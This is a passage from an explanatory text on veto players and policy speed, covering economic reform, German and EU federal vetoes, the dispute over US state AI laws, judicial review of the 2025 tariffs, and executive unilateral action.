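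This contrast fits the theory, but it compares an emergency measure with ordinary legislation. In 2001 the United States enacted the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the September 11 attacks and three days after the final bill was introduced. Different parties controlled the House and the Senate at the time, whereas in 2009 and 2010 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. If each party counts as one veto player, the faster law passed when there were more veto players. After the attacks, almost everyone wanted to move policy in the same direction, and the number of veto players matters much less when that is so.

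### How an additional veto player can increase reform

Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, argue that adding a veto player can lead to more reform when the players agree on the direction of change. The added player cannot enlarge the winset but may gain the right to propose a policy, and so choose a different one from within it.

On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, suppose that the status quo is 0 and a player at 4 decides alone. Policy moves to 4. If a player at 7 joins and becomes the agenda setter, the first player will accept anything up to 8, so the new player proposes 7 and policy moves seven points instead of four. If the status quo is 5, however, the first player alone would move policy to 4, but the two together cannot agree on any change. An additional veto player thus increases change only if everyone wants to move in the same direction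 and the new agenda setter wants to go further than the old one.

Gehlbach and Malesky looked for this pattern in 24 countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. When communism collapsed, most politicians there agreed that the old economic system could not continue, but they disagreed about how far reform should go. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development scored each country every year on its progress in eight kinds of reform. Gehlbach and Malesky converted the average score to a scale from 0 to 100 and used Henisz's index to measure veto players.

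In countries that had barely begun to reform, a rise of one standard deviation in the index (0.225) went with about two additional points of reform a year, roughly half the average annual change. The effect shrank as reform advanced and turned negative at a reform score somewhere between 43 and 51. This turning point came later for reforms that few people opposed. It was an estimated 72 or so for trade liberalisation, but only 40 for enterprise reform, which threatened more people's interests.

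Jahn's objection to Henisz's index applies to this study, although two other measures of veto players gave similar results. A more serious weakness is that Gehlbach and Malesky did not measure who controlled the agenda. They inferred its importance from the change in the sign of the effect, which other mechanisms could also produce, so the pattern in the data is better established than its cause. In the later journal version, *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky 2010), they propose a different mechanism, in which additional veto players weaken special interests that prefer inefficient reforms. Their 2007 paper cites a similar argument by Joel Hellman, who suggested that those who had profited from partial reform were less able to capture the executive when other groups were also well represented.

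In the 2010 model, having several veto players also makes a later government less likely to reverse the reform. This conflicts with the common view that a country must choose between keeping its policies stable and being able to change them. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, a paper published the same year by the Inter-American Development Bank, also rejects that view. It treats policymaking as a game that the same players repeat, and argues that some countries can be better than others at both keeping policies stable and changing them.

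These results do not overturn the usual expectation for established democracies. Gehlbach and Malesky expect veto players to reduce change in areas such as tax, trade and labour law in rich countries, where the players are more likely to disagree about the direction of reform.

### How much veto players explain

Angelova and colleagues' estimates make it possible to compare veto players with economic pressure and party positions. The governments in their sample introduced an average of 17.7 reform measures a year.

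| Change in circumstances | Predicted difference in reforms per year |
|---|---|
| The economy shrinks over the year | 3.4 more |
| Unemployment exceeds 11.6 percent | 3.3 more |
| The government is very far from its predecessors' position instead of very close to it | 4.4 more |
| The parties of a minimal winning cabinet are very far apart instead of very close | 5.6 fewer |
| The parties of any other cabinet are further apart | No detectable difference |

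"Very far" and "very close" here mean the 95th and 5th percentiles of the sample. In a minimal winning cabinet, the distance between the parties can therefore matter at least as much as a recession or a change of government. Governments also introduced about 20 percent fewer reforms in election years, and about 9 percent more for each additional year left in the term.

Veto players explain much less of the overall variation in the number of reforms, because their effect appears in only about half of the observations. A statistical model that includes the country, the electoral calendar and the distance between the parties accounts for about 27 percent of the variation. Replacing the distance between the parties with economic conditions and the government's distance from its predecessors raises the figure to 30 percent. Putting the distance between the parties back in, and allowing its effect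 to differ for minimal winning cabinets, raises it to 31 percent. Veto players therefore add about one percentage point, while economic conditions and the government's distance from its predecessors together add three or four. More than two-thirds of the variation remains unexplained.

The one-point figure probably understates the importance of institutions, because the researchers compared governments only within each country. This leaves out lasting differences between countries, such as Britain's usual single-party governments and Italy's usual coalitions. The figure also measures the number of reforms rather than their speed, for which the evidence is even weaker. Däubler found no effect on the speed of cabinet bills, which made up 62 percent of the social entitlement bills that became law in his three countries.

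The number of veto players therefore poorly predicts how quickly an established democracy will act on a particular proposal. A forecaster would do better to identify the parties whose votes the government needs, then consider how far apart they are on that issue and whether an emergency or a recent election has given them a shared reason to act.

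## Federalism and regional vetoes

Regional governments affect the speed of national policy in two ways. Some share in national decisions and can refuse their consent. The German states do this in the Bundesrat, and national governments do it in the Council of the European Union, where their ministers vote on EU laws. In other cases, each region decides for its own territory. A uniform national policy then takes many decisions instead of one, but a single region can adopt the policy without waiting for the others. Many federations use both arrangements. The German states, for example, vote together on federal tax law but run their own schools.

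### The joint-decision trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained why German federalism and the European Community, the EU's predecessor, both kept policies that many of their members thought poor. In both systems, the centre could not decide without the direct agreement of the member governments, and that agreement had to be unanimous or nearly so. A government that benefited from an existing policy could therefore keep it by refusing to agree to a change. Scharpf gave the example of the Community's farm policy, which guaranteed prices so high that large surpluses accumulated. Any cut would have hurt farmers in some member country, whose minister could block it.

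Scharpf called this a trap because the same governments would also have to agree to change the voting rule, and those that benefit from a veto have little reason to give it up. He thought the outcome depended partly on how governments negotiated. They could still reach good decisions if they looked together for the best solution, but if each bargained for its own advantage, they would have to compensate everyone who stood to lose.

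There are ways out of the trap. The Single European Act, which moved many decisions from unanimity to majority voting, took effect the year before Scharpf's article appeared. Scharpf acknowledged in 2006 that he had paid too little attention to the European Commission and the Court of Justice, which can sometimes change policy without the governments' agreement.

### The Bundesrat before and after 2006

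The governments of Germany's sixteen states share the Bundesrat's 69 votes, and each casts its three to six votes as a block. A bill that requires consent needs 35 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Parties that govern a state together usually agree that it will abstain when they are divided on a bill. A party in opposition nationally can therefore withhold a state's votes even if it is only the junior partner there.

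Until 2006, a little over half of German federal laws needed the states' consent in the Bundesrat. The states carry out most federal law, and if a bill told their officials what procedures to follow, the whole bill usually needed consent. A constitutional reform that took effect in September 2006 let each state depart from most such rules and, in exchange, removed the need for the states' joint consent to them.

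The Bundestag's research service applied the new rules to laws passed between 1998 and 2005 and estimated that about a quarter would have needed consent. The actual share since the reform has been just under 40 percent. One reason is that the reform also introduced a consent requirement for laws that oblige the states to pay for benefits or services. Minor administrative laws and major tax laws also count equally in this share, and most major tax laws still need consent because the states receive part of the revenue.

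A federal government can secure states' consent by compensating them. In July 2000 German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder lacked a Bundesrat majority for his tax cuts. He won one by offering money and financial assurances to several states, including Berlin, Brandenburg and Bremen, where his Social Democrats governed with the Christian Democrats, the main federal opposition party.

A regional veto does not necessarily delay a change that benefits the states. On March 4, 2025, German party leaders announced a plan to loosen the constitutional limit on borrowing and create a 500 billion euro infrastructure fund. Amending the constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The Bundestag approved the plan on March 18, and the Bundesrat approved it three days later with 53 votes. The plan gave the states 100 billion euros from the fund and let them borrow more.

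### Majority voting and speed in the European Union

Jonathan Golub (1999), in *In the Shadow of the Vote?*, studied how long the Council took to adopt directives proposed between 1974 and 1995. Directives are EU laws that set a goal and leave each country to write the detailed rules. Golub found that directives subject to majority voting passed faster than those that needed unanimity. Heiner Schulz and Thomas König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, reached the same conclusion using Commission proposals from 1984 to 1995. Both studies also found that proposals took longer when the European Parliament had a larger role.

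The Single European Act extended majority voting, which shortened lawmaking, and gave the Parliament a second reading of many laws, which lengthened it. Comparing average speed before and after the Act would therefore mix the two effects. The studies separate them by comparing proposals under different procedures, but governments did not assign those procedures at random. They kept unanimity for the subjects on which they most feared losing a vote, such as taxation, and these might have moved slowly under any rule. Golub added in 2007 that several earlier studies had wrongly assumed that a voting rule has the same effect on a new proposal as on one that has been waiting for years. The direction of the voting rule's effect on speed is better established than its size.

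Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, counted the combinations of EU governments that could pass a law. Fifteen members can divide for and against in 32,768 ways. If the vote must be unanimous, only one of these passes a law. Under the weighted majority rule used before the Treaty of Nice, a 2001 agreement on voting, 2,549 did.

| Rule | Members | Combinations able to pass a law |
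|---|---|---|
| All governments must vote in favour | 15 | 0.003% |
| Weighted majority before Nice | 15 | 7.8% |
| Nice rules | 25 | 3.6% |
| Proposal of the European Convention, 2003 | 25 | 22.5% |
| Compromise reached in Brussels, 2004 | 25 | 10.1% |

These percentages do not measure a law's chance of passing. Tsebelis warns that they do not account for preferences, and that governments with nearly identical preferences may repeatedly form one of the few winning combinations.

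The negotiations over these rules also illustrate Scharpf's trap. The Nice rules gave Spain and Poland 27 votes each and Germany 29, although Germany had about twice the population of either. The Convention proposed to abolish the weighted votes and require a majority of countries representing 60 percent of the population. Spain and Poland blocked this in December 2003, so the Nice rules stayed in force. A 2004 compromise raised the thresholds to 55 percent of countries and 65 percent of the population, but the EU did not start using them until November 2014.

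Governments can sometimes avoid a veto by choosing a different legal basis. The EU's freeze on the Russian central bank's assets used to lapse unless all 27 governments renewed it every six months, which gave each of them regular leverage. In December 2025 the Council made the freeze indefinite under an emergency treaty article that requires only a qualified majority.

### Why American states can refuse, and how they copy one another

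American state governments have no vote in Congress, and voters have elected senators directly since 1913. But the federal government cannot order the states to carry out its policies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that Congress may not compel a state to pass a law. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) it ruled that Congress may not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. The Court reasoned in part that voters would not know whom to blame if one government gave the orders and another carried them out.

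Congress can still have federal officers do the work, pay states to cooperate, or pass a law that overrides conflicting state law (preemption). But in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not pressure states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by threatening to take away all their existing Medicaid funding. About half the states had joined the expansion when it began in 2014, and ten still had not in 2025.

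A state can make a federal policy much slower to implement by refusing to help, but its refusal does not prevent the federal government from adopting the policy. Immigration is the main current example, because federal agents rely on local police and jails to find and hold people. Law360's *Minn. Judge Tosses DOJ Sanctuary Policies Suit* reports that in July 2026 a federal judge dismissed the Trump administration's suit against Minnesota's limits on such cooperation, holding that the state was not unlawfully trying to regulate or thwart federal enforcement. In November another judge permanently barred the administration from making public safety grants depend on states' help with immigration enforcement, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*.

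When states decide separately, one of them may adopt a policy quickly, but the policy can take decades to reach them all. Suppose each of fifty states has a 5 percent chance of adopting a policy in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one adopts it in the first year is 92 percent, but on average it takes almost ninety years for all fifty to do so. In practice states influence one another, which shortens the process. Jack Walker (1969) studied 88 policies in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*. Those first adopted between 1870 and 1899 took about fifty years on average to spread to all the states that eventually adopted them, while those first adopted between 1930 and 1966 took about 25. The later policies appear to have spread faster partly because they had not yet had time to reach the slowest states.

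*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, 2008) gives several reasons why governments adopt one another's policies. They may learn that a policy worked elsewhere, compete for business or residents, imitate a larger neighbour, or respond to pressure from a higher level of government. Interest groups speed up the process by writing model bills. A 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that at least 10,000 state bills were copied almost entirely from such models over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of them became law.

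### The dispute over state AI laws

In 2025 legislators introduced AI bills in all fifty states, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Congress had passed no general AI law, so federal law did little to limit what the states could do. Opponents of state regulation first tried to stop it by federal statute. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Because it was a budget bill, senators who opposed the moratorium could not block it with a filibuster.

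Republican senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so it would meet the rules for budget bills, then negotiated a shorter, five-year version. That compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, its chief advocate, also voted for removal once he knew the moratorium would lose. By November Republicans were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

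President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and he denied some federal broadband money to any state whose AI rules the administration judged "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, who argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order did not repeal any state laws, so its effect depended on whether lawsuits and the loss of money would change what states did. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard, which again needed the agreement of the veto players who had refused the moratorium.

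State legislators, some of them Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). In 2025, California and New York had passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to plan against catastrophes such as a biological attack. Illinois built on these laws and added a yearly independent audit. Its bill passed almost unanimously in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, less than ten months after California's governor signed the first of the three laws. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a state-led push for a national framework.

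Colorado, by contrast, retreated from a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, which it had passed in 2024 and then postponed to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered the company's request to block it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. On May 14, before the court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The lawsuit may have hastened the retreat, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once.

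Minnesota banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department supported the company in August. On July 31 and again on September 4, the court declined to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The court did not decide whether the ban violates the right to free speech, and xAI has appealed.

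State officials can also act without new laws. On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI under existing consumer protection law (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing.

A bipartisan House draft released in June would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It drew criticism from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who wrote the draft, then backed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. The bill would set national rules for advanced AI on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and stop states from adding their own obligations for developers in those areas. By September 17, committees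 had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed that state laws stricter than the federal rules should remain in force.

The states may have made a federal law more likely by changing the status quo. In 2024 a company that opposed regulation could prefer that Congress do nothing. By late 2026 inaction left that company facing different rules in California, New York and Illinois, so it might prefer a single federal standard. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards partly to avoid such a patchwork. The change has not yet produced a federal law.

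### Where a campaign could start

Someone who wants to influence policy quickly can start a change more easily when regions decide separately than when they share a veto, which mainly makes it easier to stop a change.

| Arrangement | Needed for a change across the whole territory | Enough to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| German law that needs consent | The Bundestag and 35 of 69 Bundesrat votes | State governments that withhold 35 votes |
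| EU unanimity | No objection from any of 27 governments | One government |
| EU qualified majority | 15 governments with 65% of the population | 13 governments, or four with more than 35% of the population |
| The same law in every US state, without Congress | 50 states | One state |

When the EU requires unanimity, a campaign for change must persuade every government, while a campaign to keep the status quo needs only one and can choose the easiest to persuade. In the United States, a campaign for change can begin in the most receptive state. In 2025 one party controlled both the governorship and the legislature in 38 of the 50 states. Such a state has one veto player if each party counts as one, though governors sometimes veto their own party's bills, as California's did with an AI safety bill in 2024.

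A single state can also affect the whole country if companies find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to sell different versions of a product. National practice then follows the strictest large state. Someone who wants tighter rules needs to win only there, while someone who wants looser ones has to persuade every strict state or get Congress to preempt their rules. Trahan's proposal would preserve this asymmetry, whereas a federal law that also barred stricter state rules would remove it.

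When a campaign wins a state law, gridlock in Congress protects it from federal preemption, which would require an act of Congress. The state's own legislature can still undo it, as Colorado's did when it replaced its 2024 AI law before the law took effect.

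## Judicial review as a veto after the decision

Unlike a parliament or a coalition party, a court normally rules after the decision, and only if someone brings a case. Its veto therefore affects how quickly a policy is reversed more than how quickly it is adopted. A senator can vote against a bill without giving reasons, but judges have to give legal ones, so a government that loses can rewrite the policy to meet the court's objections.

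Most countries now have some form of judicial review. According to figures cited by the OECD, 38 percent of constitutions explicitly provided for it in 1951 and 83 percent did in 2011. Countries differ in how soon a challenge can begin and how long the judges may take.

### Review before and after a law takes effect

In France, the Constitutional Council can examine a law after parliament's final vote and before the president signs it. The president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber, or any sixty deputies or sixty senators can refer the law. It cannot take effect until the Council rules, which must happen within one month, or eight days if the government declares the matter urgent. President Macron's pension reform, which raised the retirement age from 62 to 64, cleared parliament on March 20, 2023. On April 14, the Council struck out several minor provisions but upheld the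 higher age, and Macron signed the law that night.

Review of this kind adds little to the time it takes to adopt a law, but it can often change the law, because the opposition usually has sixty members willing to sign a referral. *The Politics of Constitutional Veto in France* attributes the Council's frequent vetoes to electoral competition, which shapes how the majority, the opposition and the Council behave towards one another. Since 2010, people involved in a lawsuit have also been able to challenge a French law already in force.

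American federal courts can review a law or order only after it has been made, and only if someone shows that it has harmed them or is about to. The case may then pass through three levels of court with no general deadline. In Germany, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag can challenge a new law without having suffered any harm, but the Constitutional Court has no deadline either. In December 2008, German lawmakers gave the federal criminal police new powers, including secret searches of computers. The court ruled in April 2016 that parts of the law were unconstitutional, but let most of those parts stay in force until mid-2018 so that parliament could amend them. For those parts, reversal took about nine and a half years.

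### The dispute over whether courts are veto players

Tsebelis holds that constitutional courts are veto players only formally. As Hönnige, Engst and colleagues describe his position, the other veto players always absorb them because of how the courts are composed. Politicians choose the judges, often by a procedure that requires support from several parties, so candidates with extreme views are rarely appointed. In the earlier example, with veto players at 4, 6 and 9, a court at 5 or 7 would have no policy reason to strike down anything that all three had accepted.

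In his 2000 article, Tsebelis gives courts a larger role, which depends on what they interpret. He counts a court as an additional veto player when it interprets the constitution, because an ordinary law cannot overrule it. He cites the French Constitutional Council as an example. As power moved between left and right, majorities on both sides ended up copying the Council's exact wording into their laws so that it would not strike them down.

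When a court interprets an ordinary statute, the legislature can pass a new one, so the court has no veto. But the court can still set policy if the veto players disagree. Suppose the same three players have passed a vague law on air pollution. If judges read it as requiring a strictness of 5 or 8, no new law can reverse them, because both values lie in the gridlock interval. If they read it as 2, all three players would agree to raise it. With a single veto player at 4, any reading other than 4 could prompt a new law. The more the veto players disagree, the more freedom the judges have. Tsebelis illustrates this with the Supreme Court's rulings on school segregation and abortion. But those rulings rested on the Constitution, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to amend the Constitution than of how hard it is to pass a statute.

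Nicos Alivizatos, a Greek constitutional lawyer, had argued in 1995 that judges in Western Europe do act as veto players, and that how much they do so depends on the type of review, how centralised the state is and how polarised its politics are. Sylvain Brouard and Christoph Hönnige (2017) tested the absorption claim by comparing the positions of the courts and the legislative veto players in the United States, France and Germany from 1974 to 2009. Absorption ranged from 11 to 71 percent across the three systems, depending on who sat on the court, who controlled the government and which legislative procedure applied. They therefore call courts conditional veto players.

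This is a better description than "always absorbed", partly because judges often stay in office long after the politicians who chose them. But courts also vetoed some laws when they were absorbed, which their policy positions alone cannot explain. Brouard and Hönnige suggest that some judges were acting strategically. Judges may also have thought the law required these vetoes.

The absorption argument is weakest when an executive acts alone. A president and two chambers that disagree can absorb a court whose preferences lie between theirs, so that it adds no constraint on policy change. If the president decides alone, the court is redundant in the model only if its preferences are identical to the president's.

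### Interim orders and *Trump v. CASA*

A lawsuit against a policy can take years, but a judge can suspend the policy in the meantime. In the United States, the challenger generally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that a later victory could not repair. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to stop recognising the citizenship of many children born in the country to parents who were there illegally or temporarily. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the order three days later, before it took effect.

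Three federal judges then issued universal injunctions, which bar the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued, as Lawfare recounts. Any one of several hundred trial judges could therefore stop a national policy, at least until a higher court stepped in, and challengers could look for a sympathetic judge. In March the administration asked the Supreme Court to rule only on the injunctions, not on whether the order was constitutional.

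On June 27, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* that universal injunctions "likely exceed" the authority Congress has given federal courts. Yale Journal on Regulation's *What Trump v. CASA Means for the Future of Universal Relief* notes that the Court suspended the injunctions only in part. They still protected the people and organisations that had sued, as far as needed to give them complete relief.

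Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025) describes two ways judges can still block a policy nationwide. They can certify a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, or issue a broad order if nothing narrower would fully protect the plaintiff. The Court did not decide whether judges can cancel an agency's regulation for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. On July 10, thirteen days after the decision, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of affected children and blocked the citizenship order again. A national block is now harder to obtain because lawyers must show that the class members' claims are similar enough to decide together. Until they do, a policy may apply to some people and not to others.

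Interim orders can also keep a policy in force. If the government loses, it can ask for a stay, which suspends the ruling during the appeal. Stays kept Trump's emergency tariffs in effect for most of their existence, although the government lost in every court that decided whether they were lawful.

### The emergency tariffs of 2025

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, and Congress has passed several laws that let the president impose them under set conditions. Trump instead imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Act does not mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them.

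The Congressional Research Service's *Court Decisions Regarding Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2025) covers the tariff orders and the early lawsuits. The trade court ruled on May 28, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Within two days, a district court in Washington reached the same conclusion in a separate case brought by two educational toy makers.

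| Date | Event | Days since the worldwide order |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2025 | Trump orders tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing drugs and illegal immigration | |
| April 2 | Trump orders tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost all trading partners, citing trade deficits | 0 |
| April 14 | V.O.S. Selections, a wine importer, and other small businesses sue in the Court of International Trade | 12 |
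| May 28 | The trade court rules both sets of tariffs unlawful; the appeals court suspends the ruling | 56 |
| August 29 | The appeals court agrees, by seven votes to four, that the tariffs are unlawful, but leaves them in force | 149 |
| September 9 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case quickly | 160 |
| November 5 | The Supreme Court hears arguments | 217 |
| February 20, 2026 | The Supreme Court rules that the Act does not authorise tariffs | 324 |

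The worldwide tariffs lasted 324 days from order to reversal, and the earlier ones lasted 384. The trade court ruled 44 days after the importer sued. Appeals took another 268 days, 83 percent of the 324, while companies kept paying the tariffs. Trump could change the tariffs far faster than the courts could review them. In April 2025 he raised the new tariff on Chinese goods from 34 percent to 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent.

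The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the president by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The majority reasoned that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them, and that when Congress grants tariff powers, it does so explicitly and with limits. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case.

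Trump had appointed two of the justices in the majority, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, so knowing who appointed the judges would not have been enough to predict the result. Because the ruling interpreted a statute, Congress could have reversed it with an ordinary law. Trump's party controlled both chambers, but Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, judged Congress unlikely even to extend Trump's replacement tariffs before the midterm elections.

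Those replacements came on the evening of the ruling, when the White House proclaimed a 10 percent tariff on imports under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, as Steptoe's *US Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) describes. Section 122 allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days, after which Congress must approve any extension. In May 2026 the trade court ruled two to one that these tariffs were also illegal. The appeals court let the government keep collecting them, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). They ran for their full 150 days, which shows that a policy designed to be short can expire before the appeals are decided.

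On July 24, as the temporary tariffs expired, new ones of 10 to 12.5 percent took effect on 60 trading partners that supply 99 percent of American imports. ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reports that the administration accused these partners of failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour. The administration used section 301 of the same Act, which requires a finding of unfair trade practices but sets no 150-day limit. Small businesses sued at once, arguing that Trump was reimposing duties the Supreme Court had ruled illegal, according to South China Morning Post's *US small businesses sue Trump administration over new ‘forced labour’ tariffs* (2026). They were still pressing their case in October, Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court* reports.

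The Supreme Court therefore ended one legal basis for the tariffs without restoring the trade policy of 2024. The ruling did reduce their size, however. Wiseman reports that monthly revenue from import taxes fell about 30 percent, from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026.

Returning the money has taken longer. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that importers had paid about $166 billion under the unlawful orders. Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ordered refunds on March 4, 2026, then suspended his order two days later so that customs officials could build a system for paying them (BDO, *United States Supreme Court Reins In IEEPA Tariff Authority*, 2026). By August the government had paid back more than $115 billion, or about 69 percent.

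The administration argues that *Trump v. CASA* bars Eaton from ordering refunds for companies that never sued, while Eaton has said that the decision's limits do not apply here (ABC News, *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers*, 2026). A class action that the trade court certified on October 8 may settle the matter. It could cover more than 330,000 importers, and Rogelberg reports that the government has until December 9 to answer the request for automatic refunds. If reversing the tariffs includes repaying importers, the reversal is still incomplete 22 months after the first order.

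### What a ruling cannot undo, and how governments resist

Even full refunds would go to the importers, so a family that paid higher prices would recover the difference only if the seller passed the money on. A company that closed because of the tariffs is unlikely to reopen. Tariffs are still among the easier policies to undo, because customs officials record each payment. A court cannot restore a demolished building or bring back someone the state has executed. Someone who persuades an executive to act may therefore get much of what they wanted even if the courts later rule against the policy.

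Courts also rely on other officials to obey them. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give itself the power to cancel executive decisions without passing a law, yet Congress went on to write hundreds more such provisions. Judges may hold back when they expect defiance. *Signalling non compliance threats* finds that a court is less likely to strike down a policy if lawmakers had ignored advice that it was unconstitutional, since this suggests they might also ignore a ruling. In one of its examples, German lawmakers would not give way in advance over a 2008 police law, though the court did eventually strike down part of it.

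A government with enough votes can change the court's powers. In Hungary, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution on their own. That October the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on large severance payments to public employees. Three weeks later, parliament amended the constitution so that the court could review tax and budget laws on only a few narrow grounds, and passed the tax again. In May 2011 the judges used one of the remaining grounds, human dignity, to strike down part of the new version.

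Parliament had already changed the nomination rules so that the governing side could choose judges without opposition support. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 members to 15 and filled the new seats. By 2013 judges chosen under these rules were a majority, and the court was much less likely to block the government.

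## How executives act without the other veto players

A count of veto players shows how many people must agree to a new law, but presidents and prime ministers can change much policy without passing one. President Trump imposed the emergency tariffs of 2025 and issued the order against state AI laws without a vote in Congress. The United States has three institutional veto players, but only one person had to agree beforehand in both cases. Formal counts can therefore overstate how long a change will take. How long the change lasts depends mostly on who can undo it and how many votes they need.

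### Orders, delegated powers and decrees

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal officials. It cannot override a statute or a constitutional right, as States United Democracy Center's *Executive (Dis)Order* explains, so it works only where the law leaves the president a choice. That still gives presidents broad discretion. Franklin Roosevelt interned Japanese Americans, Harry Truman desegregated the armed forces and John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by unilateral action, according to Magazinnik's lecture in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. Presidents also use proclamations, memoranda and national security directives, which counts of executive orders leave out.

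Congress often passes a broad law and lets the president or an agency decide the details, which gives them much of their room to act alone. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule binds anyone, which can take a year or more. The law makes an exception for "good cause". *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of April 9, 2025, that relied on this exception to let agencies repeal certain rules without asking for comments. Acts of Parliament also give British ministers powers to make law. The House of Commons can reject many of the laws they make this way, but last did so in 1979.

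Some constitutions let the government issue decrees with the force of law. An Italian decree takes effect at once and lapses unless parliament approves it within 60 days. Parliament can still reject the decree, but by then people have begun to adapt to the new policy, so rejecting it is more disruptive than rejecting an ordinary bill. The French government can pass some bills without a vote unless a majority of the National Assembly votes the government out. It did this with the 2023 pension reform, and the motion to remove the government fell nine votes short.

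### Howell's model of unilateral action

In his 2003 book *Power without Persuasion*, the political scientist William Howell examines when a president can change policy without the consent of Congress or the courts. He adapts Krehbiel's model, in which the middle member of Congress proposes a bill that must survive the filibuster and the president's veto. In Howell's version, the president changes the policy first, the courts then check whether the change was lawful, and Congress responds last, under the same rules as in Krehbiel's model.

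Suppose the status quo is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the president prefers 9 and the middle member of Congress prefers 5.5. The filibuster pivot, the senator whose vote would complete the sixty needed to raise the policy, prefers 4. The veto-override pivot, the member whose vote would complete the two-thirds needed to lower it over the president's veto, prefers 7. No law can change this status quo. The senator at 4 would block any increase. The president would veto any decrease, and the member at 7 would refuse to override it.

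The president now orders a move to 7. Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to bring the policy back down, but the member at 7 already has the policy they like best, so the order stands. The members who would have refused to lower the policy from 5 also prevent Congress from lowering it from 7.

The president would gain nothing by going further, as the table shows.

| The order sets policy at | The member at 7 would accept | Congress's response | Final policy |
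|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 8 | None, because the senator at 4 blocks any increase | 6 |
| 7 | Nothing else | None | 7 |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | A law just above 6, passed over a veto | Just above 6 |
| 9 | 5 to 9 | A law at 5.5, passed over a veto | 5.5 |

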